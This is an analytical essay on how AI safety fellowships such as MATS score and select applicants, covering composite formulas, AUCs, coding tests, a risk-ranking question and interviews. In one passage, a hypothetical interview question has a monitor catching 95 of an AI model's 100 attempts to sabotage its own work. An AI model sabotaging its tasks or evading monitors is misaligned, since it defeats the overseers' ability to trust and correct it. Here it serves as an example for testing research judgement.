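Local organizers who use BlueDot's material can select applicants differently. The *Course Intake Form* for one in-person group taking AGI Strategy has no question about career plans. The organizers ask what applicants have read, why they want to take the course now, and which aspect of advanced AI development they consider most "neglected, misunderstood, or concerning". Lucia could answer the last question by writing about what worries her, and Hugh could pick an argument for catastrophe that he thinks people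 have misunderstood.

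## Scoring research and technical skill at fellowships

Applicants to research fellowships usually have some past work, so organizers can rate that work as well as their plans. The formula and results for the composite score that MATS used in summer 2026 are both available, so anyone can work out what earned points and whether mentors agreed.

### The formula for Empirical applicants

The language-model grader gave each applicant five ratings, for research skills, machine-learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. MATS first combined the three technical ratings:

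technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

It then calculated the composite score, which runs from 0 to 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Multiplying the weights gives machine-learning engineering 17.5% of the composite, software engineering 10.5% and mathematics 7%. Soft skills count for more than twice as much as mathematics. The formula has no term for stated concern or engagement with arguments, although a good grasp of the arguments might raise someone's research rating.

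In the two rounds before summer 2026, MATS's central reviewers scored applicants' "AI safety motivation" alongside their research independence, publications and technical execution, according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Streams made most of the selection decisions in those rounds, so the motivation score may have had little effect. By summer 2026, the central score had far more influence on selection, but it no longer included motivation.

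### How the relevance multiplier works

MATS adjusted the research rating for how closely an applicant's experience matched the streams they were applying to, then put it into the formula. Applicants with a direct match kept the full rating. MATS multiplied the rating by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

Suppose Petra, the machine-learning researcher who has never thought much about AI risk, gets 3 for research skills, 3 for each kind of engineering, 2 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.8, which adds 0.98 to her composite, and her soft skills add 0.30. The rest of her composite depends on her research and its relevance.

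| Relevance of Petra's research | Research rating after the multiplier | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (× 1.00) | 3.00 | 2.78 |
| Adjacent (× 0.85) | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Distant (× 0.60) | 1.80 | 2.18 |

Petra loses 0.60 points for distant research, more than the 0.53 or so she would lose if the grader decided she had no skill at machine-learning engineering. That loss could easily decide whether a mentor ever reads her application, because empirical applicants who reached the streams had an average composite of 2.46, while most of those who didn't averaged 1.78.

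Nearly all the streams work on making AI safer, so the surest way to have directly relevant experience is to have done AI safety research. The multiplier rewards that research whatever the motive. A researcher who studies the inner workings of language models out of curiosity, and who dismisses the idea of catastrophe, gets the full 1.00. Petra could get it too if she had written papers on a topic such as tricking models into misbehaving and applied to a stream on that subject.

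Lucia, who left her job out of worry but has no research record, gains nothing from the multiplier, because it can only preserve or shrink a research rating and hers would be close to zero. If MATS had instead added points for involvement in the field, she might have earned some for courses and reading groups.

People worried about AI are probably more likely to have done safety research, so the multiplier may favor them on average. It also favors people who have already found a mentor or a place on another program. MATS currently tells applicants that "prior AI safety experience is not required". People without it may apply, but under the 2026 formula, an applicant with a top research rating could score up to 0.8 points higher with direct experience than with distant experience.

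### Did mentors agree with the composite?

The composite's AUC was 0.82 among all Empirical applicants but only 0.68 among those who applied to streams. The gap arises because the larger group also includes 892 people who did not apply to any stream. Of those who did apply, 147 were ranked and 644 were not. MATS's two AUCs imply that a ranked applicant had a higher composite than an unranked stream applicant about 68% of the time, and than someone who had not applied to a stream about 93% of the time. The 0.82 is the weighted average of these two rates.

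The 93% mostly reflects MATS's own cutoff, and range restriction may make the 68% look a little low.

Applicants with high composite scores did much better overall. Streams ranked 29% of the top fifth of Empirical applicants, 8% of the next fifth and no more than 3% of any fifth below that. Almost everyone in the top fifth reached the streams, so most of them were considered but not ranked.

MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* suggested relying on the composite even more, by excluding roughly the bottom 30% to 40% of the final-stage Empirical pool on the grounds that nobody there had a real chance. Its own table contradicts this. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the second and 30% of the third, compared with 38% of the highest. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked people in the table. Some of these low scorers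 had probably advanced through another track or a special route, so the composite may have missed what they were good at, which is a reason not to use it as a cutoff.

The precise weights seem to matter less than the argument over them might suggest. MATS chose them by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* later calculated which weights would best have predicted the streams' choices. It used 480 final-stage applicants who had all five ratings, 65 of whom the streams had ranked.

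| Rating | Weight MATS used | Weight that best fitted the streams' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, after the multiplier | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The fitted weights had an AUC of 0.71 in this group, against 0.67 for the weights MATS used. Counting all five ratings equally also gave 0.67. Some of the small improvement would probably disappear on new data, because weights tend to do best on the data used to fit them. Changing the relevance multipliers made almost no difference.

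The zero for machine-learning engineering is odd, and it was slightly negative before the analysts rounded it up. Mentors who run experiments on language models presumably don't prefer bad engineers. A likelier explanation is that applicants who passed the composite despite weak engineering must have been unusually strong in other areas. Engineering ratings also overlap with the software and mathematics ratings, so their effects are hard to separate.

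Mentors may have been right to ignore small differences in the composite. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and 87 applicants' results on a research-engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI used for their joint stream. All 87 had already passed several rounds of cuts, though.

### What different mentors looked for

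MATS used one formula for all Empirical streams, although their work varies. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Others test whether models have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. Control and oversight researchers look for ways to supervise a model that might be working against them.

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each rating predicted selection by these three families of streams, holding the other ratings fixed. In the table below, zero means no relation, and a higher number means applicants with a better rating were more likely to get onto a list.

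| Streams | Research skills | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The 1.16 means that an applicant whose mathematics rating was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical gap between two applicants) had about three times the odds of making an interpretability list. For control and oversight streams, the same increase in software engineering or soft skills raised the odds by about 60%. Nothing strongly predicted which applicants the evaluation streams chose, though better soft skills seemed to lower the odds.

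Evaluation mentors probably don't avoid good communicators. The −0.43 could easily be chance. The three families ranked only 41, 60 and 59 people respectively, and the calculation left out about half of the applicants because they lacked at least one rating. The result for mathematics in interpretability is large enough to take more seriously, and it fits the work.

If it is right, the common formula had a drawback. When two applicants are identical except that one gets 4 for mathematics and 2 for machine-learning engineering, and the other gets the reverse, the engineer's composite score is 0.21 points higher. Interpretability mentors would probably prefer the mathematician, but near the cutoff they might see only the engineer.

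Individual streams appeared to disagree with the composite even more. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with how 25 streams ranked their chosen applicants. The correlations run from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. But several of these streams ranked only five people, and a random ordering of five people gives a correlation of at least 0.6 or at most −0.6 about a third of the time. Some of the streams also did policy work, for which the Empirical composite was not intended.

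Mentors publish different requirements. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of how neural networks behave, asks for a strong mathematical background. For a biosecurity stream, the most important criterion is whether applicants will keep trying new approaches to a problem, including phoning companies and building prototypes, and a science or engineering degree is optional.

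Some of the disagreement between mentors and the composite must therefore come from skills that the composite weighted badly or didn't measure. Motive may also have influenced mentors, because they could read what applicants wrote about it, but the skill ratings alone can't show how much.

### The CodeSignal test

Many MATS applicants have also taken a programming test from CodeSignal, a company whose tests employers use to screen programmers. The standard version, the Industry Coding Assessment, gives candidates 90 minutes to build one piece of software in four stages, each building on their earlier code. They begin with basic operations and unusual cases, then add functions that process data. Not everyone is expected to finish. A computer scores the result, so MATS could test hundreds of people without asking mentors to read their code.

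CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* describes the test as one for senior software developers. It covers problem solving, organizing data, and reworking existing code, but candidates don't have to train a model, design an experiment or decide whether a result is convincing. Petra would do well, but Hugh would fail, and MATS would learn nothing about his ability to analyze an argument. Applicants may be able to reuse a score from another AI organization. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant recalls submitting one from a recent application to Anthropic.

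CodeSignal scores predicted admission fairly well in the three rounds before summer 2026. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, with 499 to 924 test-takers per round.

This doesn't prove that the test measures what mentors value. Reviewers in those rounds saw the scores during selection and may have favored high scorers for that reason. The analysts also gave a score of zero to anyone caught cheating. Cheaters presumably had little chance of admission whatever their ability, so including them makes the test look more predictive.

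For summer 2026, MATS switched to a custom version of the test. Among Empirical applicants who reached the streams, it predicted who would make a list with an AUC of 0.61, according to MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier, much higher AUC, because the test was different, most of the weaker applicants had already gone, and the analysts were predicting a place on a list instead of admission. Adding the CodeSignal score to the composite improved prediction very little, raising the AUC from 0.68 to 0.69.

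Fourteen applicants missed the composite cutoff but advanced on their CodeSignal scores, and streams ranked five of them. MATS calls this a clear success because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the usual way. But those lowest scorers had an average composite of 0.06, far below the average for applicants MATS rejected, so they can't have advanced because of their composite. A better comparison is with all Empirical applicants who reached the streams, 19% of whom were ranked. The CodeSignal group still did better, at 36%, but with so few people the difference could be luck.

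*The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, written by someone at MATS, cites CodeSignal scores, mentors' ratings and job placements as evidence that fellows' technical ability keeps rising. The scores are the weakest of the three, because when a program selects partly on a test and competition for places grows, the people it admits will tend to score higher even if they are no better at research.

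The analysts recommended that MATS drop CodeSignal or give it less weight, mainly because fellows with higher scores hadn't received better ratings from their mentors. MATS still tested technical skill for winter 2027. The first form included a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and MATS told Empirical applicants that the coding assessment at the next stage would take three to five hours.

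### Scoring policy and governance applicants

Under the Empirical formula, Hugh would have had almost no chance. Suppose he gets 3 for research skills, 3 for soft skills and nothing for technical execution. If the grader considers his philosophy research distant, his composite is 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.35.

MATS scored Policy & Strategy and Technical Governance applicants on a different rubric, which replaced technical execution with analytical communication. Hugh could earn points there for clear reasoning, his main strength. This is the closest that MATS's central scoring came to rewarding engagement with arguments, but analytical communication is a general skill that someone could presumably show in a report on fisheries without ever having thought about AI risk.

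The rubric still included research skills, with separate multipliers for policy and technical relevance. Most applicants had direct or adjacent experience in at least one of these areas. As with the Empirical composite, applicants could do well if they had worked on related problems, however dangerous they thought AI was.

MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC for predicting who would make a list of 0.71 for Policy & Strategy and 0.75 for Technical Governance. Both figures include people whom MATS rejected before they reached a stream, so the comparable figure for the Empirical composite is 0.82, not 0.68. The policy rubric seems to have predicted mentors' choices somewhat less well than the Empirical composite, but the uncertainty is large because streams ranked only 30 Policy & Strategy applicants and 25 Technical Governance applicants. For Policy & Strategy,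 the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.81.

The separate ratings suggest that past research mattered most here too. Among 423 applicants whom MATS assessed with this rubric, the research skills rating predicted selection with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for analytical communication and 0.61 for soft skills. Streams ranked none of the 91 people with a research rating of 2 or lower. These figures don't support the analysts' conclusion that communication predicted selection about as well as research did. Writing well probably helped applicants like Hugh less than having studied something relevant.

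### Scoring at ARENA and LASR Labs

Neither ARENA nor LASR Labs appears to publish a formula like the one MATS used, although both describe their selection steps. When someone commented that the application form for ARENA's sixth round was long, an organizer replied that ARENA wants to learn about people's AI safety experience, career plans and technical experience, and to see how they engage with AI safety material. The organizer added that nearly every part of the form was useful and that the team had struggled to find anything to cut. All of these things may count, but applicants can't tell whether a thoughtful answer about AI safety would make up for mediocre code.

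In 2024, applicants to ARENA's fourth round filled in a form, then took a coding test, and then had interviews. If ARENA used the test to decide whom to interview, anyone who did badly on it would have had little chance to explain themselves. ARENA judged that its selection had worked well, noting that ten participants had more than four years' experience in software engineering and four had or were pursuing a doctorate. This is good evidence that ARENA found capable programmers, but it doesn't show whether less experienced people would have gained more from a course that teaches technical skills.

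LASR Labs selects its winter 2027 participants through a skills assessment and an interview, the same two steps it announced for summer 2026. Every item on its published list of criteria is a skill, so the assessment is probably central to the decision. LASR Labs could still use the interview to consider qualities it hasn't listed, including motive.

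## The question that asks applicants to rank AI risks

On the first form for summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks. It gave each applicant a *risk-ranking score* from 0 to 100, with higher scores for rankings closer to a reference ranking. The analysts call this the theory-of-change alignment score.

MATS doesn't appear to have published the question's wording, the list of risks, the reference ordering or the scoring formula. Its page for the round describes the stages of admission but gives none of these details.

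*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* lists the question as one of three ways to check whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS was considering whether to filter applicants more aggressively on this point, and the analysts offered their results as partial evidence. But applicants who rank risks aren't stating their reasons for working on AI safety, so it isn't obvious what a high score means.

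### How an ordering could become a score

An invented version of the question shows what such a score can pick up. Suppose the list has five risks, and the reference ordering is:

1. People lose control of AI systems.
2. Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon.
3. A small group uses AI to seize power.
4. AI causes mass unemployment.
5. AI makes biased decisions about people.

Five risks form ten pairs. If the score is the percentage of pairs that an applicant puts in the same order as the reference ranking, a perfect match scores 100, the exact reverse scores 0, and random rankings average 50.

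Lucia, the worried former marketer, moves unemployment up to second because of something she heard on a podcast. That reverses two pairs, so she gets 80. A researcher who studies discrimination in hiring puts biased decisions first and unemployment second, and leaves the others in order. She reverses seven pairs and gets 30.

Hugh, the philosopher, could get very different scores for the same beliefs, depending on how the question is worded. He thinks people are unlikely to lose control of AI systems, so if the question asks which risks are most likely, he puts loss of control last and gets 60. If it asks which risks would be worst if they happened, he puts it first and could get 100.

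Experts' ratings can also produce different orderings. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets readers sort risks by the share of experts who called them catastrophic or by their average severity on a five-point scale. If a fifth of the experts rate a risk 5, the top rating, and the rest rate it 1, its average is 1.8. A risk that everyone rates 3 has a higher average, even though nobody calls it catastrophic.

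The reference ordering therefore can't be correct in the way a solution to a mathematics problem is. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* cites a large survey of AI experts by Grace and colleagues, who found that "different respondents give very different answers" to many questions and that the phrasing affected their answers. Those experts were asked for forecasts, and MATS may have asked something easier to agree on. Still, an applicant who knows the subject well could have good reasons to rank the risks differently from the reference.

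When MATS chose mentors for winter 2024–25, it wanted opinions on research directions from "a range of perspectives" within the field. The reference ordering may also combine several people's opinions. Even so, when answers are compared with a single ordering, an applicant who thoughtfully disagrees with it gets the same low mark as one who has no idea what the risks are.

An ordering also doesn't measure how worried an applicant is. Hugh thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but someone who thinks it almost certain could submit the same list. In the invented example, Lucia is more frightened than Hugh and can still score lower. The risk-ranking score measures agreement with the reference, not stated concern or knowledge of the arguments.

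### Whom the streams ranked

MATS had risk-ranking scores for 2,199 applicants. Those ranked by at least one stream tended to have higher scores (AUC 0.646, 95% interval 0.607 to 0.688). Among the 791 Empirical applicants who applied to streams, the AUC was 0.612 (interval 0.562 to 0.661). Both intervals lie well above 0.5, the value expected by chance, so the relationship is probably real, though modest.

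MATS also divided applicants into fifths by their scores. In the table below, "considered closely" means that at least one stream invited the applicant to a work test or interview, or ranked them. The last column is calculated from the headcounts implied by MATS's percentages.

| Fifth | Applicants | Average score | Considered closely | Ranked | Ranked, among those considered closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
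| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 28% |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

The analysts recommend keeping the question as "a cheap and effective screen". An applicant can order a short list in a few minutes and a computer can mark it, but its effectiveness depends on how MATS would use it. The percentages imply that the streams ranked 17, 23, 37, 47 and 64 people from the five groups, from lowest to highest, or 188 in all. If MATS had rejected the bottom two fifths, it would have removed 887 applicants, about 40% of the pool, and lost 40 of the 188 people whom the streams ranked.

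A random cut of the same size would have lost about 75, so the score does much better than chance. But a fifth of the people mentors wanted is a lot to lose, especially since the cutoff wouldn't have saved mentors much work. A language model was already doing most of the early reading, and the streams had looked closely at only about 152 of those 887 applicants. On the front page of the analyses, MATS more cautiously recommends continuing with the score without "blindly" trusting it.

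The analysts also say that most of the relationship arose before the final stage, because people with low scores were less likely to reach the streams. Their figures don't support this very well. The AUC among final-stage Empirical applicants is about three quarters as far above 0.5 as the AUC for the whole pool, and the two intervals overlap considerably. (The comparison is imperfect because the whole pool includes people from other tracks.)

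The table also fits poorly with that account. People in the highest fifth were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to be considered closely. Among those considered closely, people in the highest fifth were again about twice as likely to make a list. So a good part of the fourfold difference arose after mentors had taken an interest, when many of them had work tests or interviews to judge by. A high score seems to have gone along with something mentors liked when they looked closely at applicants.

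### What the score added to the composite

MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the risk-ranking score to the composite score raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705 among the 791 final-stage Empirical applicants. The gain was 0.028 before rounding, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.062.

Adding the risk ranking would put about three more pairs in the right order out of every 100 pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant. The interval includes zero, so the true gain may be nothing. It also includes a gain of about six pairs, which would be quite useful from such a short question.

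People in the highest fifth were four times as likely to be ranked, yet the score added little. Overlap with the composite could partly explain this. Suppose streams rank 20% of applicants with strong composites and nobody with a weak one, whatever they think about AI risks. If 80 out of 100 people with high risk-ranking scores have strong composites, streams rank 16 of them. If only 20 out of 100 people with low scores do, streams rank four. The difference is fourfold, but anybody who already knew the composites would learn nothing more from the risk-ranking scores about who gets ranked.

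Overlap probably wasn't the main reason for the small gain at the final stage, though. An AUC can be converted into a distance between the average scores of ranked and unranked applicants, measured in standard deviations, if the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The composite's AUC corresponds to a distance of about 0.65 and the risk-ranking score's AUC to about 0.40. If the two scores are unrelated within each group, the distances combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

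combined distance = √(0.65² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.76

This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, almost exactly what MATS found. So among people who had reached the streams, the risk ranking seems to have contained information that the composite mostly lacked. The two measures may have overlapped more in the whole pool, because the composite cutoff had already removed many of the people who would have shown the overlap.

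A simpler explanation for the small gain is that the fourfold difference compares only the two ends of the pool. The AUC covers every pairing of a ranked applicant with an unranked one, and many of those pairs have similar risk-ranking scores. Even in the highest-scoring fifth, streams ranked only about 15% of applicants.

Other instruments did not clearly improve on the composite either. On its own, the risk-ranking question predicted the streams' choices about as well as the CodeSignal programming test, which added even less to the composite. The first part of a test of research judgement added 0.051 among 394 people, but its interval also just includes zero.

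### Did reviewers see the answers?

Mentors could have favored applicants who agreed with the reference ordering only if the people or models making decisions received the answers or something based on them. The composite wasn't an obvious way to pass that information on, because its formula has no term for the risk ranking.

The risk ranking could more plausibly have affected selection through the language model that read the first form. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, the model received each applicant's materials and descriptions of the streams, then recommended whether the applicant should advance to each stream. Streams could see these recommendations at the final stage. If the materials included the risk ranking, an answer close to what the model expected could have earned a more favorable recommendation, even if no mentor saw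 the answer.

Mentors ranked 5.9% of the applicants the model rated "strong advance" for their stream and 2.1% of those it rated "lean advance", so its recommendations correlated with mentors' choices. But the model rarely advised against anyone who had reached this stage, recommending advancement in 91% of the 9,143 applicant-stream pairings. MATS doesn't say whether the model was given the risk ranking.

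MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* recommends giving final-stage reviewers in later rounds a count of the measures, out of five, on which an applicant is above the median. One of the five is the risk-ranking score. Reviewers in summer 2026 presumably didn't have this count, but they may still have seen the applicants' answers.

The count had an AUC of 0.680 for predicting the streams' choices, about the same as the composite. But if MATS gave the count to reviewers, applicants would earn a point for an above-median match with the reference ordering, just as they would for an above-median composite. A program could easily start rewarding agreement this way without intending to.

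The results can't show that MATS rewarded agreement, because it is unknown whether anyone saw or used the scores or the answers behind them. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* makes a similarly weak inference. It notes that applicants whose text looked AI-written tended to have lower composites, and suggests that reviewers were marking such text down. That may be true, but people who let a model write their applications may also have had less to write about. Showing the risk ranking to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and hiding it from the rest would give much better evidence about whether it influences them.

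### Four explanations for a high score

Even if no reviewer saw the answers, something made high scorers more likely to be ranked. They may have shared the program's beliefs, known its views, known the arguments, or been more able.

*Shared belief* is the explanation closest to what MATS wanted to measure. Applicants who agree with mentors about which risks matter most may propose projects the mentors like and get on well with them in interviews, which would fit the pattern in the table. The analysts call the score the strongest of their "mission-alignment signals". It predicted selection better than the number of earlier programs or the length of earlier involvement did, but that doesn't show that commitment was the reason.

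*Knowledge of the arguments* fits the pattern too. An applicant who can explain how a loss of control would differ from deliberate misuse is better prepared to choose an experiment and say why the result would matter. People who have studied the models of AI risk that MATS expects applicants to know probably know the usual reasons for ranking one risk above another. But people like Hugh may know those reasons and reject them. If this explanation is right, the score measures knowledge but is biased against dissenters.

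*Knowledge of what the program thinks* is easy to acquire. MATS states on its advice page that its goal is to reduce catastrophic risks, so even Petra, who is new to the subject, could guess that catastrophes rank above everyday harms. MATS bars applicants from using language models to write any part of their applications, but a list in the right order contains no prose for a detector to check.

The problem extends beyond MATS. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a technical governance fellowship, a commenter suggested stating the criteria for the first screen plainly, so that applicants who "happen to already know" them wouldn't have an advantage. If organizers did the same for a risk-ranking question, though, every applicant could copy the reference ordering, and the test would be useless. They would have to ask applicants to explain their rankings as well.

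Guessing the organizers' views doesn't alone easily explain why high scorers still did better among applicants whom mentors had considered closely, because a good guess shouldn't help much with an experiment. But good guessers might also have friends in the field who know what mentors like, and that could help them.

General ability could help applicants with both the question and the work tests. Careful readers notice whether they are supposed to judge likelihood or severity, and people who reason well may make fewer arbitrary choices. Past research or engineering skill is an unlikely explanation at the final stage, because the overlap with the Empirical composite is small. Careful reasoning could still be the explanation, because the composite had no separate rating for it.

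Knowledge and reasoning ability seem to me the most likely explanations, given how well high scorers did when mentors looked at them closely. But shared belief would produce similar figures.

 

MATS could separate the four explanations by collecting a little more data.

| Explanation | What MATS could do | What it would find if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Ask new fellows for their orderings again, anonymously, before the program starts | High scorers give almost the same answers when nothing depends on them |
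| Knowledge of the arguments | Have applicants argue both sides of a disputed pair of risks, and grade them without regard to which side they favor | People who argue well do well with mentors even if they depart from the reference |
| Knowledge of what the program thinks | Ask applicants for their own ordering and for the one they expect MATS to prefer | Correct guesses predict selection even among people who disagree with the reference |
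| General ability | Compare applicants who did equally well on a reasoning test | The risk-ranking score no longer predicts selection |

The reasoning test on the winter 2027 form could provide the data for the last comparison if MATS also asks those applicants to rank the risks.

Mentors' evaluations may not show whether a high risk-ranking score reflects knowledge or commitment. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors rate fellows separately on AI safety knowledge, mission alignment, domain skill and research execution, so MATS could check which of these ratings goes with a high risk-ranking score. In earlier rounds, however, mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all of them. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports that a single factor, which looks like a general impression of the fellow, accounted for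 60% to 70% of the variation.

MATS may already have dropped the question. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone accepted for autumn 2026, describes a first form with a résumé, references and two essays about past experience and how the applicant thinks about AI safety. It doesn't mention ranking risks, though the applicant may have left that out. In an essay, Hugh could at least explain why he would put loss of control last.

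## Work tests, written questions and interviews

Mentors usually want more than a form and a score before they commit months to someone. For winter 2027, MATS applicants answer questions set by each stream, and mentors often follow up with interviews and work tests. Interviews and work tests take much more time per person than forms, so programs mostly save them for applicants who pass earlier rounds. They also let applicants show a mentor how they think instead of describing themselves.

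### Asking why and asking how

Suppose a mentor who studies how to supervise untrustworthy AI models asks applicants, "Why do you want to work on this?" Lucia would probably give the most moving answer. Petra would have to make up a reason, and Hugh would have to decide how candid to be about his doubts.

The mentor could instead describe an invented result, in which a monitoring system caught 95 of a model's 100 attempts to sabotage its own work, and ask what the applicant would want to know before relying on it.

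Petra asks about false alarms. If the system flags 2% of honest actions and only one action in 10,000 is sabotage, about one alarm in 200 is real, and the staff will soon stop reading them. Hugh asks who devised the 100 sabotage attempts, because a model that chose when to sabotage might do something the researchers hadn't thought of. Lucia says that one missed attempt could be enough to cause a disaster. She may be right, but the mentor learns little from her answer about how she would do the research. None of the three answers shows how worried the applicant is.

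Mentors' questions vary a lot. In summer 2024, some MATS mentors asked about past research and others asked for a follow-up to a published paper. Mentors also set conceptual questions about alignment, which would suit Hugh, and an experiment to run in an online notebook, which would suit Petra.

A research proposal can test several qualities at once. The mentor Lee Sharkey asked for one as part of his selection process, according to MATS's *AI Interpretability*, an undated page from an earlier round. His criteria included scientific thinking, engineering, how deeply applicants had engaged with the safety literature, and whether their research interests fitted a well-developed account of how the work would help. The last two criteria test engagement with arguments fairly directly, although applicants who doubt the whole field might find it hard to explain how their work would help.

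Even a question about the applicant can reward how they think. In *Lateral workshop applications*, organizers advise applicants not to spend long repeating their résumé when asked about their strengths, and report that curious, open-minded answers do well. Applications written by language models, which the organizers discouraged but did not ban, consistently did worse.

### Twelve interview invitations in summer 2024

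One applicant to MATS's summer 2024 round logged about 31 hours on the application process. They wrote answers for 13 of the round's 40 mentors, received 12 interview invitations and got five offers. The applicant later learned that this was an unusually good result, and MATS had rejected the same person in earlier rounds.

Three of the applicant's 12 invitations came from the 13 mentors who had received written answers. The other nine came from the remaining mentors, who numbered at most 27, so the applicant did at least as well with mentors they hadn't written answers for. They accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer, though they eventually chose an opportunity outside MATS.

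Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and one lasted 75. Mentors most often asked for ideas about a problem they planned to study, such as deception or robustness, and then asked follow-up questions until the ideas became concrete. Career plans were the next most common subject. Technical questions about machine learning and questions about past experience came up less often. Nobody asked why a particular stream interested the applicant or asked for a mathematical formula.

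Mentors wanted to know what the applicant planned to do later, but spent more time finding out whether the applicant could think of a good experiment. The applicant had prepared by studying the mentors' papers in detail, and later wished they had spent more of that time practicing coming up with research ideas.

Mentors were most interested in the applicant's work on a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge and their work at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering or survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests counted far more than other experience.

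This fits MATS's figures for summer 2026, when research skill, adjusted for relevance, was among the best predictors of whom mentors chose. But the applicant saw only the questions and the decisions, not the mentors' scores. The applicant's résumé may also explain why nobody asked about motive. A mentor might well ask Petra about hers, but has little reason to ask someone who has already worked at METR whether they care about AI safety.

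### One applicant at seven programs

A second applicant compared seven programs that ran between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. The applicant had done security research during an internship at an insurance company and had written a paper unrelated to safety. In the table below, MARS is a mentored program that begins with two weeks in Cambridge, and CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence.

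| Program | Hours spent | References | Tests and interviews | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | None | Project questions, two half-hour interviews | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | Two | Stream questions, CodeSignal programming test, research proposal | Rejected |
| Astra | 17.5 | Two | CodeSignal, five-hour research exercise, written tasks, half-hour interview | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Two, after the first round | Recorded interview, one-hour live interview | Offer |
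| LASR Labs | 4 | None | Machine-learning test | Declined the final interview |
| MARS | 3–4 | None | Project questions | Rejected |
| CHAI | 3 | None | Programming test | Undecided at the time of writing |

The applicant spent about 60 hours in all, more than a third of that on a program that rejected them. They used nearly the same résumé everywhere except SPAR and got mixed results, so it is hard to treat one rejection as a judgment of anyone's ability. SPAR rejected the applicant by mistake, which surprised both mentors who had interviewed them, and then accepted them after the organizers cleared up a misunderstanding about the selection process.

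Astra's five-hour exercise was the closest of these tests to real research. Applicants received a topic, came up with hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation. Petra would probably enjoy the exercise. Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute asked for essays on subjects such as a research agenda or questions worth studying. Hugh could do well on those if he knew enough about the field.

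ERA probably came closest to testing how applicants engage with arguments. In the recorded interview, applicants had 30 seconds to think about a prompt and five minutes to answer it. The live interview had many abstract questions and, in the applicant's view, required a solid understanding of AI safety and existential risk. They liked ERA's process best because it made them think harder about their own views. They don't say whether the interviewer would have welcomed an argument that the risk is small.

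Applicants can also misjudge how they did. In the Astra interview, one applicant ran out of time on a coding problem and could only explain the solution aloud. The interviewer then asked about a research proposal the applicant had mentioned on the form but barely remembered. The applicant felt terrible afterwards, but received the offer they eventually accepted.

### What applicants can see

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant with no machine-learning experience on their résumé. For autumn 2026, they spent 20 to 25 hours writing 14 answers, about 4,500 words in all, for nine streams. Eight streams rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, interviewed them for 25 minutes and then gave them a place.

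One applicant had the impression that their written answer was the main reason they got an interview. In it, they named the models they would use and the tests they would run, and explained how intermediate results would change their thinking. At the interview they presented a paper they had received the day before, then discussed their research interests. They had scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently well below most other applicants.

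The 2024 applicant spent only six or seven hours on the first written answers, roughly half an hour per mentor, and thought the answers mattered less than they had once believed. Both applicants could be right, because someone with a strong record may get interviews despite hasty answers, while someone without one may need the answers to show what they can do. But the 2026 round had different mentors, and neither applicant could see how an interviewer had weighed the résumé against the writing.

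Interviews can also reveal whether applicants understand what they wrote. The OpenAI interviewer brought up the applicant's written answer and the Astra interviewer brought up the forgotten proposal, and neither applicant was ready. Now that a language model can draft a plausible proposal in a minute, a mentor may learn more from a few follow-up questions than from the proposal. But those questions may also penalize someone who wrote an excellent proposal two months earlier and has forgotten the details after applying to six other programs.

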